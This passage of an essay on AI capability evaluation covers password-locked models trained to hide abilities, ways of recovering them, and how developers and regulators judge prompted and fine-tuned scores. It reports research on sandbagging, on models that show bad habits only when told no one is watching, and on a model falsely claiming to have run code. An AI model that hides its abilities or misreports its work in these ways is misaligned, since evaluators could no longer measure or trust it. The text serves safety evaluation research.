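Researchers could settle much of this for one task by extending the earlier proposal to train Llama-8b on between 1 and 1,000 turning routes. They could first teach the model the answer format on routes with fixed directions, then vary the number of trained parameters from a dozen to millions and train with rewards as well as written solutions. If the ability was latent, a few routes and a few hundred parameters should recover most of the 55-point gap, and the bits per example should fall from the start. If training taught it, small runs should recover little of the gap, and the bits per example should rise before they fall. Researchers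 could then sample the untrained model on the same routes to see whether it follows a turning walker correctly more often than chance.

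## Tests on models whose hidden ability is known

No one can check these methods on a natural gap, because no one knows the right answer. If ten examples brought Llama-8b from 6% to 40% on the turning walker's routes, there would be no independent record of whether it could already follow them. Researchers get around this by taking a model that can do a task and training it to hide the ability. They then try to bring the ability back without using the secret that reveals it, and score each method by how much it recovers:

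share of the hidden ability recovered = (score after elicitation − score while hidden) / (score with the secret − score while hidden)

If a model scores 70% with the secret and 10% without it, a method that reaches 55% has recovered three quarters of the ability.

### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues train a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contains a secret password, and otherwise to copy the answers of a much weaker model. These weak answers are real attempts at the task, because the researchers first trained the weak model to imitate a strong one.

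The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most training prompts without it contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so the model learned to ignore other odd sentences. The real password is about ten tokens long, so a tester is very unlikely to find it by chance.

One short prompt is enough to bring out the locked ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself, as a dictionary would for translating single words. They call the ability hidden if the tester doesn't know a reasonable prompt that brings it out. Their models therefore represent cases where a search for prompts has failed, and they test how well fine-tuning works in those cases. The experiments don't compare fine-tuning with prompting, and the researchers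 made no special effort to make the locks withstand clever prompts.

### How many demonstrations were enough

The researchers fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers without the password, then tested them on new problems.

| Task | Model with the hidden ability | Model it imitates | Good demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion parameters | Pythia, 1 billion | Often one |
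| Mathematics problems | DeepSeek Math, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion | Often one |
| Explaining errors in programs | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion | Few, but recovery was incomplete |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Mistral, 7 billion | Pythia, 7 billion | A few hundred |

On the first three tasks, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more demonstrations because a one-letter answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize. The right choice among four options supplies at most 2 bits, so 300 answers supply at most 600 bits, which a single page of worked mathematics could easily match. A maze test with lettered answers would probably need more demonstrations than one with written routes and reasoning.

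The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from the weaker Llama-7B became better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their own score with the password, however many answers they saw. On the task of explaining errors, training on correct reference explanations also left a large gap. The gap nearly closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model whose answers the locked model had learned to imitate when given the password. The locked model probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations well, so a tester who had only those would have underestimated its ability.

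Some of the recovery occurred because the locks were weak. Further training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks, although those answers contain none of the hidden skill. This gain was much smaller than the gain from good demonstrations, so it doesn't change the main result. The later paper *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also suggests that locks are easy to remove, since training on one correct demonstration fully restored the ability of every model that had learned to underperform.

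### Recovery on other subjects and behind other passwords

Training on demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models on 512 examples from a single part of a task, such as one category of mathematics or one level of difficulty, and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was usually as high as after training on examples from every part, though results varied on MMLU. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, training on one also restored the other.

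This worked even when each subject had its own password. The researchers suggest that "give the right answer" is a simpler rule for the model than "give the right answer in biology", so training strengthens the general rule. But the separate locks were also weaker to begin with, particularly when the subjects were hard to tell apart.

The locks spread in a similar way. When the researchers left a subject out of the locking data, the model still underperformed on it, and unlocking the model took about as many examples from that subject as before.

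One variant resembles the format problems in the spatial experiments. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English with standard notation and badly in Spanish with formulas in plain characters, so the format itself acted as the password. A few good solutions in the second format were enough to make the model do well in that format, even though the locking data contained no such solutions. So a large gap in performance between two formats can close quickly if the model already has the skill in one of them.

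### Rewards without demonstrations

A tester who can't write good answers may still be able to recognize them. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several kinds of reinforcement learning for this case. In expert iteration, the locked model wrote 640 answers without the password, and the researchers trained it on the best 64. They did this for 50 rounds. In another method, the model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems and learned to prefer the right one when only one was right.

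Both methods recovered most of the ability to write programs and explain errors. They did worse on mathematics problems when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which almost never solves them. They failed when it imitated a source of random tokens.

Expert iteration depends heavily on how often the locked model is right at the start. If 1% of its answers are right, a round of 640 answers contains about six right ones to learn from. If only 0.01% are right, there is a 94% chance that the round contains none. In that case, the "best" 64 answers are a random selection of wrong ones, and training on them teaches the model nothing useful.

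Training on a few mediocre demonstrations and then on rewards often led to high accuracy in fewer steps than training on rewards alone. AlphaMaze also used worked solutions before rewards. If Dao and Vu had started with rewards on a model that solved no mazes, a failure would have been weak evidence that the model lacked the ability.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, tested several methods on the same hidden abilities. They used ordinary password locks and a harder kind based on circuit-breaking. A circuit-broken model first gets a password lock, then more training that makes its internal activations, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing.

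On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both kinds of model. Activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs but not its weights, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues also found that combining methods seemed to help, and they recommend fine-tuning where possible.

The ranking doesn't hold for every test. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several methods on both kinds of model, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral. These are the accuracies without the password:

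| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |

On the password-locked models, both kinds of prompt beat both kinds of fine-tuning by a wide margin, perhaps because the fine-tuning used too few demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues trained on only four in their main comparison, which used models prompted to underperform. If they used about as many here, we would expect poor results, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds in the MMLU experiment. These locks also taught the model to give wrong answers rather than imitate a weaker model, so a score of 18% suggests that the lock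 was still partly working.

Steering also did much better in a different form. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's average activations with and without the password. The difference gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. They then replaced each activation h with

h − (h · v)v + t*v

where t* is the average value of h · v with the password. The formula sets the activation's position along v to its usual unlocked value and leaves everything else unchanged. In one small Qwen model, that position was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked, and accuracy jumped about 60% of the way between them, near 31. Moving the position to zero would therefore achieve little, which may be why other forms of steering often fail.

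On eleven password-locked models answering multiple-choice questions, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability, while fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. On three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

Steering cannot yet replace fine-tuning, because Le and colleagues calculated the unlocked position from activations with the password in the prompt, and an outside tester wouldn't have the password. On a test of hazardous knowledge, a version without the password recovered only about 28%. The result is better evidence about the locks than about steering, since it suggests that a complicated ability can be controlled by something close to a single switch.

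The method failed on circuit-broken models. On those that Le and colleagues built themselves, steering recovered none of the hidden ability and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The models certainly still had the ability, because their accuracy with the password was within 4 points of the original level. Scoring only the answer letter can overstate success as well as failure. By that measure, steering appeared to recover 89% on the released circuit-broken model, but the model's longer text was often incoherent, and the researchers put the real recovery at 35%.

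### Hidden behaviours and small updates

The experiments on Qwen and Llama used the number of trained parameters to judge how close a model was to an ability. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, apply the idea to behaviours that a model can produce but rarely does. They choose a fraction p of the trainable parameters at random and train only those on obvious examples of the behaviour, usually for 100 steps. They then calculate

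recovered share = behaviour score after training fraction p / behaviour score after training all of them

A model with the hidden behaviour should need a smaller fraction than one without it.

The first test used five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a different bad habit, such as flattering poor reasoning or leaving out an obvious danger. Each model showed its habit only when told in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that no one would review its answers. Ten types of prompting attack, with 100 answers each, couldn't distinguish these models from versions without the habit, but training 5% of the parameters did in all five cases. The share of parameters mattered, because neither kind of model learned anything when too few were trained, and both learned when too many were.

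The method also worked on two behaviours that no one had planted. Google's Gemma3-27b sometimes expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. It learned to do so openly when Kane and colleagues trained 15% to 25% of the adapter's parameters, while two comparable models from other developers did not. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. With 5% of the parameters trained, its recovered share was 0.64 for this habit and zero for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. Other researchers had searched extensively through prompts and found only the false claims about running code.

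The Qwen comparison may be confounded, because developers train models specifically not to insult users or recommend drugs. That training could make those two behaviours slow to learn, whether or not an unusual prompt would produce them. Kane and colleagues also don't know how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, and the tester has to supply examples of the behaviour they are looking for.

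The most useful result for abilities comes from a control in which Gemma had to learn to answer English questions in Greek. It needed updates to at least 25% of its parameters to learn this as fully as it learned distress with updates to 5%. Gemma can almost certainly write Greek when asked. It needed the larger update because it had no tendency to switch languages unprompted. So if a small update fails to bring out maze solving, the model may still have the skill.

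### Whether a locked ability resembles a natural gap

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that password-locked models are comparable to models that fail naturally. A locked model can follow a simple rule about when to do well, whereas a natural failure may depend on context in more complicated ways. The locked model was also trained to give good answers whenever the password was present, which keeps those answers easy to elicit. Its weak answers came from a model trained to imitate good ones, so they may be a better starting point for reinforcement learning than a natural failure would be. They conclude that their results are more informative about deliberate hiding than about accidental failures.

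They tested one part of this objection with tiny transformers that applied sequences of simple functions to four digits. Some learned all 32 functions first and then learned to hide half of them. Others learned from the beginning to use that half only with the password. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as many demonstrations. That is still a small number, but the functions are much simpler than route planning.

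Le and colleagues found that prompting a model to underperform produces a direction in its activations nearly at right angles to the one that a password lock produces. Using reinforcement learning to hide the ability produces a third direction. Steering a password-locked model along the direction from the prompt recovered almost none of its hidden ability. Because these three ways of hiding the same ability differ so much inside the model, a failure that no one designed could differ from all of them.

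Some spatial failures may still be easy to reverse. If Qwen3-VL failed on questions about an object's viewpoint only because it answered from the camera's, a few demonstrations might be enough to correct it, as they were for the model that did badly in Spanish. The turning-walker task seems different because the prompted models lost track of the walker's heading, and a lock doesn't remove a step like that.

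Researchers could test this on Llama-8b by taking the copy that reached 61% after training on 3,000 routes and password-locking it so that it falls back to 6% without the password. They could then compare how many training routes it takes to unlock that copy with how many it takes to raise the original model to the same score. If the original needed about as many as the locked copy, its ability was probably latent. If the locked copy needed ten routes and the original needed a thousand, the original lacked more than a way to trigger the ability.

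None of these tests can rule out that a more capable model might underperform deliberately during training.

### Chess in two message formats

Fine-tuning can also miss an ability that no one has tried to hide. The post mentioned at the start uses a chess experiment to explain why a fine-tuned score doesn't bound performance in another format. The chat version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received a game up to a random point and had to give the next move.

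Some prompts put all the moves so far in one message, in standard notation (for example, 1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6). Others put each move in a separate message, with the user and the model taking turns. Both formats contain the same moves in the same order, and a person would barely notice the difference.

Before fine-tuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to a little over 25%, depending on the prompt, and even small changes in wording affected it. For instance, adding a few examples of correctly written moves made the model worse, while repeating the instruction after the game made it better.

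The experimenter then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-3.5 for each prompt, using the best of several sampled moves. When the prompts gave the whole game in one message, their wording made almost no difference after fine-tuning, and the copies tended to choose the same moves. The copies trained with the game split across separate messages also improved, but they still made clearly more illegal moves. They agreed with the one-message copies less often than GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning did when it got the whole game in one message.

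A related OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, made illegal moves 0.1% of the time as white and 0.25% as black when it continued a game record. None of the fine-tuned chat models did as well. The two models had different post-training, so the chat model may not have kept the full ability, but the result suggests that either the chat format or the chat training interfered with it and that this amount of fine-tuning didn't fix the problem.

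Readers of the post objected that it claimed too much. One expected that more examples, perhaps not a huge number, would eliminate the difference. The same reader suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service trained only a small adapter, which might have been too weak. GPT-3.5 had also probably seen an enormous number of games in standard notation, so chess could be an unusual case. Another reader pointed out that fine-tuning is easy to do badly, and that a determined effort at it might still bring out more ability than an equally determined search for prompts.

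These objections seem right. The experiment shows that one reasonable attempt at fine-tuning failed, but it doesn't show how performance would change with ten times the data. The difference was also smaller when the experimenter used a chess program to judge move quality instead of counting illegal moves. Still, a tester with a limited budget often makes only one reasonable attempt. The natural format gap in chess also remained after training that might have closed the artificial gap between English and Spanish, which is some evidence that natural gaps can be harder to close.

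### The same labels written four ways

A later study by the same experimenter used a task that the model could certainly do. GPT-4o-mini can tell whether a tweet is positive or negative if someone asks it to. In the experiment, the prompt said only to evaluate the text, and the model had to learn from 256 labelled tweets what kind of evaluation to give. The tweets stayed the same in every version, but the labels changed:

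| Positive tweet | Negative tweet | Learned the task, in English and French | Could also give the opposite answer when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Yes | Yes, at some points in training |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes, at some points in training |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Horizontal | Vertical | Yes | No |

The experimenter trained three models on each of the four sets of labels. The last column shows that two of the sets left the models less able to combine the new skill with an instruction that wasn't used in training. A tester who looked only at new tweets of the same kind would have judged all four sets successful.

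The test is a little unfair to the last two rows, because "the opposite of your evaluation" is a confusing instruction when 0 means positive, and "horizontal" doesn't apply to a tweet. All the models also had to answer in one token, without reasoning. The differences might disappear with longer answers or more varied examples.

Tests of spatial ability should vary the training format as well as the prompt. Researchers could present the same mazes in AlphaMaze's tokens, bare letters or written coordinates, and a model might learn much more from one format than from another. Predicting which format will work best is harder. The experimenter spent five months looking for a general way to do so, partly in the hope of overturning published evaluations of older models, but had not found one.

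## What a prompted score shows in a capability evaluation

Companies and governments have to decide whether a model is safe to release using scores from capability evaluations, even though prompting and fine-tuning can each miss an ability that the model has. These evaluations test what a model can do, often something dangerous such as breaking into computer systems. A success shows fairly definitely that the model has the ability, but what a failure shows depends on who will use the model and what they will be able to do to it.

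### Lower and upper bounds

Let P be all the prompts that users could give a model, and S the much smaller set that a tester tried. If s(p) is the model's accuracy with prompt p, then

highest s(p) in S ≤ highest s(p) in P

The tester's best score is a lower bound on what users can get. If some prompt gets a model to solve 60% of new mazes, the model can solve about that many, even if other prompts fail. The success has to hold on new questions, without answers in the prompt or lucky guesses. The bound also has to allow for sampling error. With 100 mazes, a score of 60% has a standard error of 4.9 points, so a cautious lower bound is about 52%.

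An upper bound needs an extra premise, which we can write with a margin m:

highest s(p) in P ≤ highest s(p) in S + m

The tester has to argue for m by comparing their own search with the effort that users will make, because the scores don't determine it. If users can also fine-tune the model, the premise has to cover every training run they could carry out as well as every prompt.

A long search can fail to find a working prompt even when users would find many. Suppose a tester draws 2,000 prompts at random from the kind that users write, and none of them works. The share of prompts that work could still be 0.15%, because a search of that size would miss them all about 5% of the time (0.9985^2000). If users send 10 million such prompts a day, about 15,000 of them would work. Users also tell each other what works, so one user's success can spread to others.

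### Redwood Research's argument

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines what would justify the extra premise. It defines a capability evaluation strictly, as one that gives an upper bound on how dangerous a model could be in a particular deployment. The developer chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of hidden weaknesses a model inserts into company code each month. They then build a similar test task, get the best performance they can on it, and estimate the real risk from the result. By this definition, a low prompted score is not a capability evaluation without an argument that it bounds the risk.

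The bound has to cover two dangers. One is that a user might get more out of the model than the testers did. Developers can guard against this with a red team that is at least as capable as the attackers it plays. The post's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for. The other danger is that the model might do better in real use than in the test because something in the real inputs brings out an ability. To guard against this, developers need a version of the model that already performs at its best, which they can try to get by prompting or fine-tuning.

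Both comparisons assume that the deployment stays the same. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can repeat the tests and respond when new prompting or training methods appear. A developer that publishes the weights would need a red team that matches the entire machine-learning research community, and no red team is likely to do so.

### Prompting a helpful-only model

A helpful-only model is one that the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. Redwood Research suggests that a developer who wants to argue that prompting this model is enough should first list the ways it might underperform. It might refuse, imitate how a person would do the task, or do badly on purpose (sandbagging). The developer then argues that helpful-only training removes most of these behaviours. This is plausible for reluctance to cause harm, because the reluctance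 would show up on many training tasks and training would correct it.

Sandbagging is harder to rule out, because a model could restrict it to the few tests that matter most. Evidence against it includes a model's inability to work out a sandbagging strategy, smooth improvement from smaller models to larger ones, and scores that fall as expected when problems get harder. According to the post, the models of its time were not capable of targeted sandbagging. Much stronger models now exist, so testers would need to recheck this.

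This argument seems less convincing for spatial failures. When a model loses track of which way a walker is facing, there is no strategy to detect, and its scores can improve smoothly with size. The post sets such accidental failures aside, on the expectation that similar arguments would deal with them. But helpful-only training would not correct a failure on drawn mazes unless it included drawn mazes or something close to them. Even after Meta's post-training, Llama-8b got 6% of the turning walker's routes right. Prompting a helpful-only model is a good way to get past refusals, but it gives little assurance about unusual tasks that general training did not cover.

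### Fine-tuning on the task itself

The alternative is to train the model on examples of the dangerous task and test it on others. The result is an upper bound only if whatever holds the model back on the test also holds it back on the training examples. Training must also penalize that underperformance and remove it.

Redwood Research describes how each of these conditions could fail. Suppose a developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model hides only its skill at colluding with other models, and collusion is among the test tasks, the training won't correct this. Human demonstrations can also be a poor model to copy. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so an agent that learned to work like a person might do worse than before. Finally, there may be too few examples to change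 the model enough, or a model trained with rewards may never try the strategy that would earn them.

Fine-tuning can also make the score too high. The post suggests that even GPT-2 could learn to behave badly whenever "2024" appears in its prompt, so training a model to do this doesn't show whether it could already hide bad behaviour this way. Developers can make the training tasks less like the test, but then training is less likely to remove whatever holds the model back on the test. For an upper bound, overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it does harm when a developer withholds a useful model because of something only training could have taught it.

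Whether these conditions hold is largely an empirical question. The post recommends testing elicitation methods on password-locked models, but acknowledges that such tests can't check for abilities developers have never managed to elicit.

### The case for measuring with prompts

Most people who use a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, can only send it text, images and files. A thorough search for prompts measures how well the model can do a task for them. Llama-8b's 61% after training on 3,000 routes would describe a model that these users can't get.

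Prompting is also easier than fine-tuning. Trying another prompt only requires generating new answers, whereas fine-tuning requires correct examples, access to the weights or a training service, and a new run for each ability. Developers can prompt one helpful-only model in many different tests. With limited resources, prompting may reveal more of a model's ability than fine-tuning, as it did on the password-locked Mistral models.

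The strongest reason to be wary of fine-tuned scores is that some of the ability may come from the training data. The small Flan-T5-large would look more capable than Llama-8b if judged only by its trained score on the turning-walker routes. EDL could help show how much of the ability came from the data. A simpler check is to train an older, freely available model on the same examples. If the older model does nearly as well, the new model adds little danger on that task, even if its own score is high.

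### Why prompts are not enough for public weights

These reasons are much weaker for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train. The developer can't withdraw it, and people can train it with methods discovered after its release. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have sometimes brought out latent abilities long after a model's release. A prompted score is evidence about users who never train the model, but a determined attacker would probably train it.

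Prompted scores can mislead for closed models too, because the developer may sell a fine-tuning service or train the model further, or someone may steal the weights. The public also has far more time to find a model's abilities than a tester with a few weeks of access. The developer can partly make up for this by giving testers advantages that users lack, such as a version that doesn't refuse requests or permission to do some fine-tuning.

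Testers should treat a failure according to how easily someone could fix it. If the output limit cut off a correct route, or the scoring program couldn't read a correct answer, they should fix the problem and rerun the item, even in the final test. If the model lost track of the walker's heading, they should try to correct this on separate practice problems but let any remaining failures in the final test stand, because correcting those would help the model with the questions meant to measure it.

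### What evaluators ask for

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarizes the checklist used by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. Its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data from leaking into development, and report both failed and successful methods. They are also supposed to fix glaring failures and exhaust the prompting techniques that could help, including chain of thought. The techniques the institute lists, none of which changes the model's weights, include better prompts, access to tools, picking the best of several answers, and running several copies of a model that criticize each other. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. It also wants testers to consider how much skill, specialist knowledge and computing power different attackers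 have.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives newer advice for outside testers on tests that a program or another model can score. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The document defines elicitation as bringing an ability out to the level that matters for the question, which need not be the maximum. Its advice on elicitation covers prompts, settings and scoring, but not training.

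The network warns against tuning prompts on the questions that produce the final score, calling this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests dividing the questions into separate groups:

- two to five questions for trying things out by hand
- 70% to 80% for choosing prompts and settings
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which testers don't look at until they have finished tuning

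These shares are a rule of thumb and work badly for small tests. Sidhu and Hockenmaier had 100 items per test. If 25 were held back for the final score, an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. Spatial tests can usually avoid this problem because a program can generate as many mazes as needed, but experts have to write the questions for many tests of dangerous knowledge.

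Advice on capability evaluations often treats fine-tuning as optional. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, recommends allowing many attempts, reading transcripts to find failures that are easy to fix, and giving outside testers at least a helpful-only version of the model. It lists training on similar tasks only as a bonus.

### What developers and the law require

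OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to matching the test method to what users can do with the model. OpenAI tries to approximate what the attacker in each of its risk scenarios could get from a model, so it tests a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available supporting software. The effort depends on the access users will have, and includes fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Releasing the weights of an existing model, or offering fine-tuning for it, can also require a new assessment. This seems right, because either change lets users do more with the same weights.

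OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Yet its safety advisers may conclude that a model is below a danger threshold if it scores below preset levels on automated tests. This is consistent only if those levels leave a large enough margin for abilities the tests missed. The company says it takes this uncertainty into account, but the main text of its framework doesn't give the size of the margin.

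OpenAI had to make such a decision in August 2026, when it tested an upcoming model called Astra. Based on internal tests and expert judgement, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level of cyber capability. This puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, since OpenAI acted because it lacked an upper bound, without waiting for a demonstrated success. The framework's April 2025 text may not apply for much longer. Later in August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

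Other companies' policies also leave a lot unspecified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The median was 17% for analysing and evaluating risk, the part that includes thresholds. These scores are for written commitments, and a company may test more carefully than its policy requires. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its score is for an earlier version.

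These frameworks now have some legal weight. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to submit a framework. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate them, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A vague promise about elicitation would be hard to enforce in either place.

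According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the European code also requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions. Showing this for a prompted score seems to require an argument about what real users can do, and the same premise is needed to treat the score as an upper bound.

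### How often papers report their elicitation

Readers can judge what a failed prompt shows only if they know how the tester ran the model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) checked how often academic papers provide this information. It found 18,574 papers evaluating language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, dated January 2022 to April 2026. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether the mode was on. The date of the evaluation appeared in 18.4% of full texts.

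An estimated 52.5% of abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A paper might report that a small model failed at diagnosis with one plain prompt, and a newspaper could then say that AI can't diagnose patients. Omitted details can make a very large difference, as the output limit did for GPT-5.2 in Vira and Harris's geometry tests.

The papers also tended to test models that were already behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and scores GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But they had to estimate the evaluation date for most papers. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Papers that state their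 dates may be more careful than the rest, so the true figure is uncertain.

Several small shortcomings in a test can add up to a large one. As an illustration, they consider nine aspects of a test, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning setting. If each one preserves 90% of a model's performance and the effects are independent, only 39% remains (0.9^9). In practice the effects interact, so this figure isn't an estimate. Their audit is good evidence that readers often can't tell what a failure means, but they didn't repeat any of the tests with better methods, so it doesn't show how many of the reported failures would disappear.

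### A danger threshold of 50%

In a hypothetical evaluation, a developer tests whether a model can plan routes through guarded buildings, and decides that the model needs extra safeguards if it solves at least 50% of the problems. The model has to write out each route, so guessing scores almost zero. The final test has 1,000 new problems.

| Method | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2,000 prompts | 12% | 1.0 points |
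| Fine-tuning on 100 examples | 48% | 1.6 points |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 81% | 1.2 points |

The 48% is not a pass. It is less than two standard errors below the threshold, so the trained model's true accuracy could easily be 50%. If accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of examples, it reaches 50% at

100 · 10^((50 − 48) / (81 − 48)) ≈ 115 examples

Fifteen more examples would be enough, and a better format for the same 100 might be enough too.

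For a closed model without a fine-tuning service, the 12% is the most relevant score. It shows that no prompt in the search got the model above roughly 12%. To claim that users will stay below 50%, the developer has to argue that better prompts would add less than 38 points. Better prompts might add more, since GPT-4 gained more than that on StepGame from a better prompt and an outside program. The search should therefore include long chains of thought, other formats for the building plans, and prompts with all 100 training examples. The developer should also repeat it as prompting methods improve.

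The fine-tuned scores are still useful in this case because they show what a thief could do with the weights. They are also a warning that a stronger successor might score above 50% with an ordinary prompt, as the results of Snell and colleagues suggest.

If the developer sells fine-tuning, the 81% score applies to any customer who can upload 1,000 examples, so the developer can't claim that the model is below the threshold. Limiting customers to 100 examples would hardly help, because the resulting 48% is too close to the 50% threshold. The developer could block training data about guarded buildings, but testers would then have to try to get past the block. Testers should also run these tests through the fine-tuning service itself, since it may train only a small adapter or restrict the settings.

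For an open-weight model, even the fine-tuned score of 81% is only a lower bound, because users can collect more examples and try other methods. Anyone with 1,000 examples and enough computing power to train on them can bring the model above the 50% threshold. If training on 1,000 examples had raised the score to only 20%, the developer could say that this training had failed, but not that the model would always stay below 50%.

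How much fine-tuning helps an attacker depends partly on how hard the examples are to get. Almost anyone can get 1,000 solved building plans if a program can generate them. But if only a few experts can write correct solutions, an attacker who has 1,000 may already have the skill, and the model mainly lets them use it more often. An attacker with the right data can do the same damage whether training revealed the ability or taught it, so the distinction matters here mostly because it affects how hard that data is to get.

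| Access | Score that matters most | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 12% | Below 50% for the prompts tried, and for users only if their searches are no better |
| Prompts and a fine-tuning service | 81%, if the service gives the same result | Above 50% unless effective limits prevent such training |
| Public weights | 81% or more | Above 50% for anyone with similar data and computing power |

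### What a report should state

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer a protocol for registering an evaluation before running it and for reporting it afterwards. Registering the plan makes it harder to stop searching for prompts when the score suits the tester. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for describing the model and its settings. For a claim that prompting failed, readers need at least the following:

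- the exact model, the date, the type of access, and the settings for reasoning, tools and output length
- every kind of prompt tried, with the full text of the best one and the number of solved examples in it
- the search budget, including how many prompts the testers tried, how they chose among them, and how many attempts the model had at each question
- for fine-tuning, the number and source of the examples, whether they included written steps, which weights the testers trained, and for how long
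- how many questions they kept for the final test, and how much these resemble the ones used for tuning or training
- the score that guessing would get with the same number of attempts, and the standard error

In the invented case, a short version might read: "We tested the model with 2,000 prompts of up to 500 tokens, chosen using separate problems. It solved at most 12% of 1,000 new problems with one attempt at each (standard error 1 point; guessing would solve almost none). After fine-tuning on 1,000 generated solutions, it solved 81%. We therefore do not claim that the model is below the 50% threshold for users who can train it."
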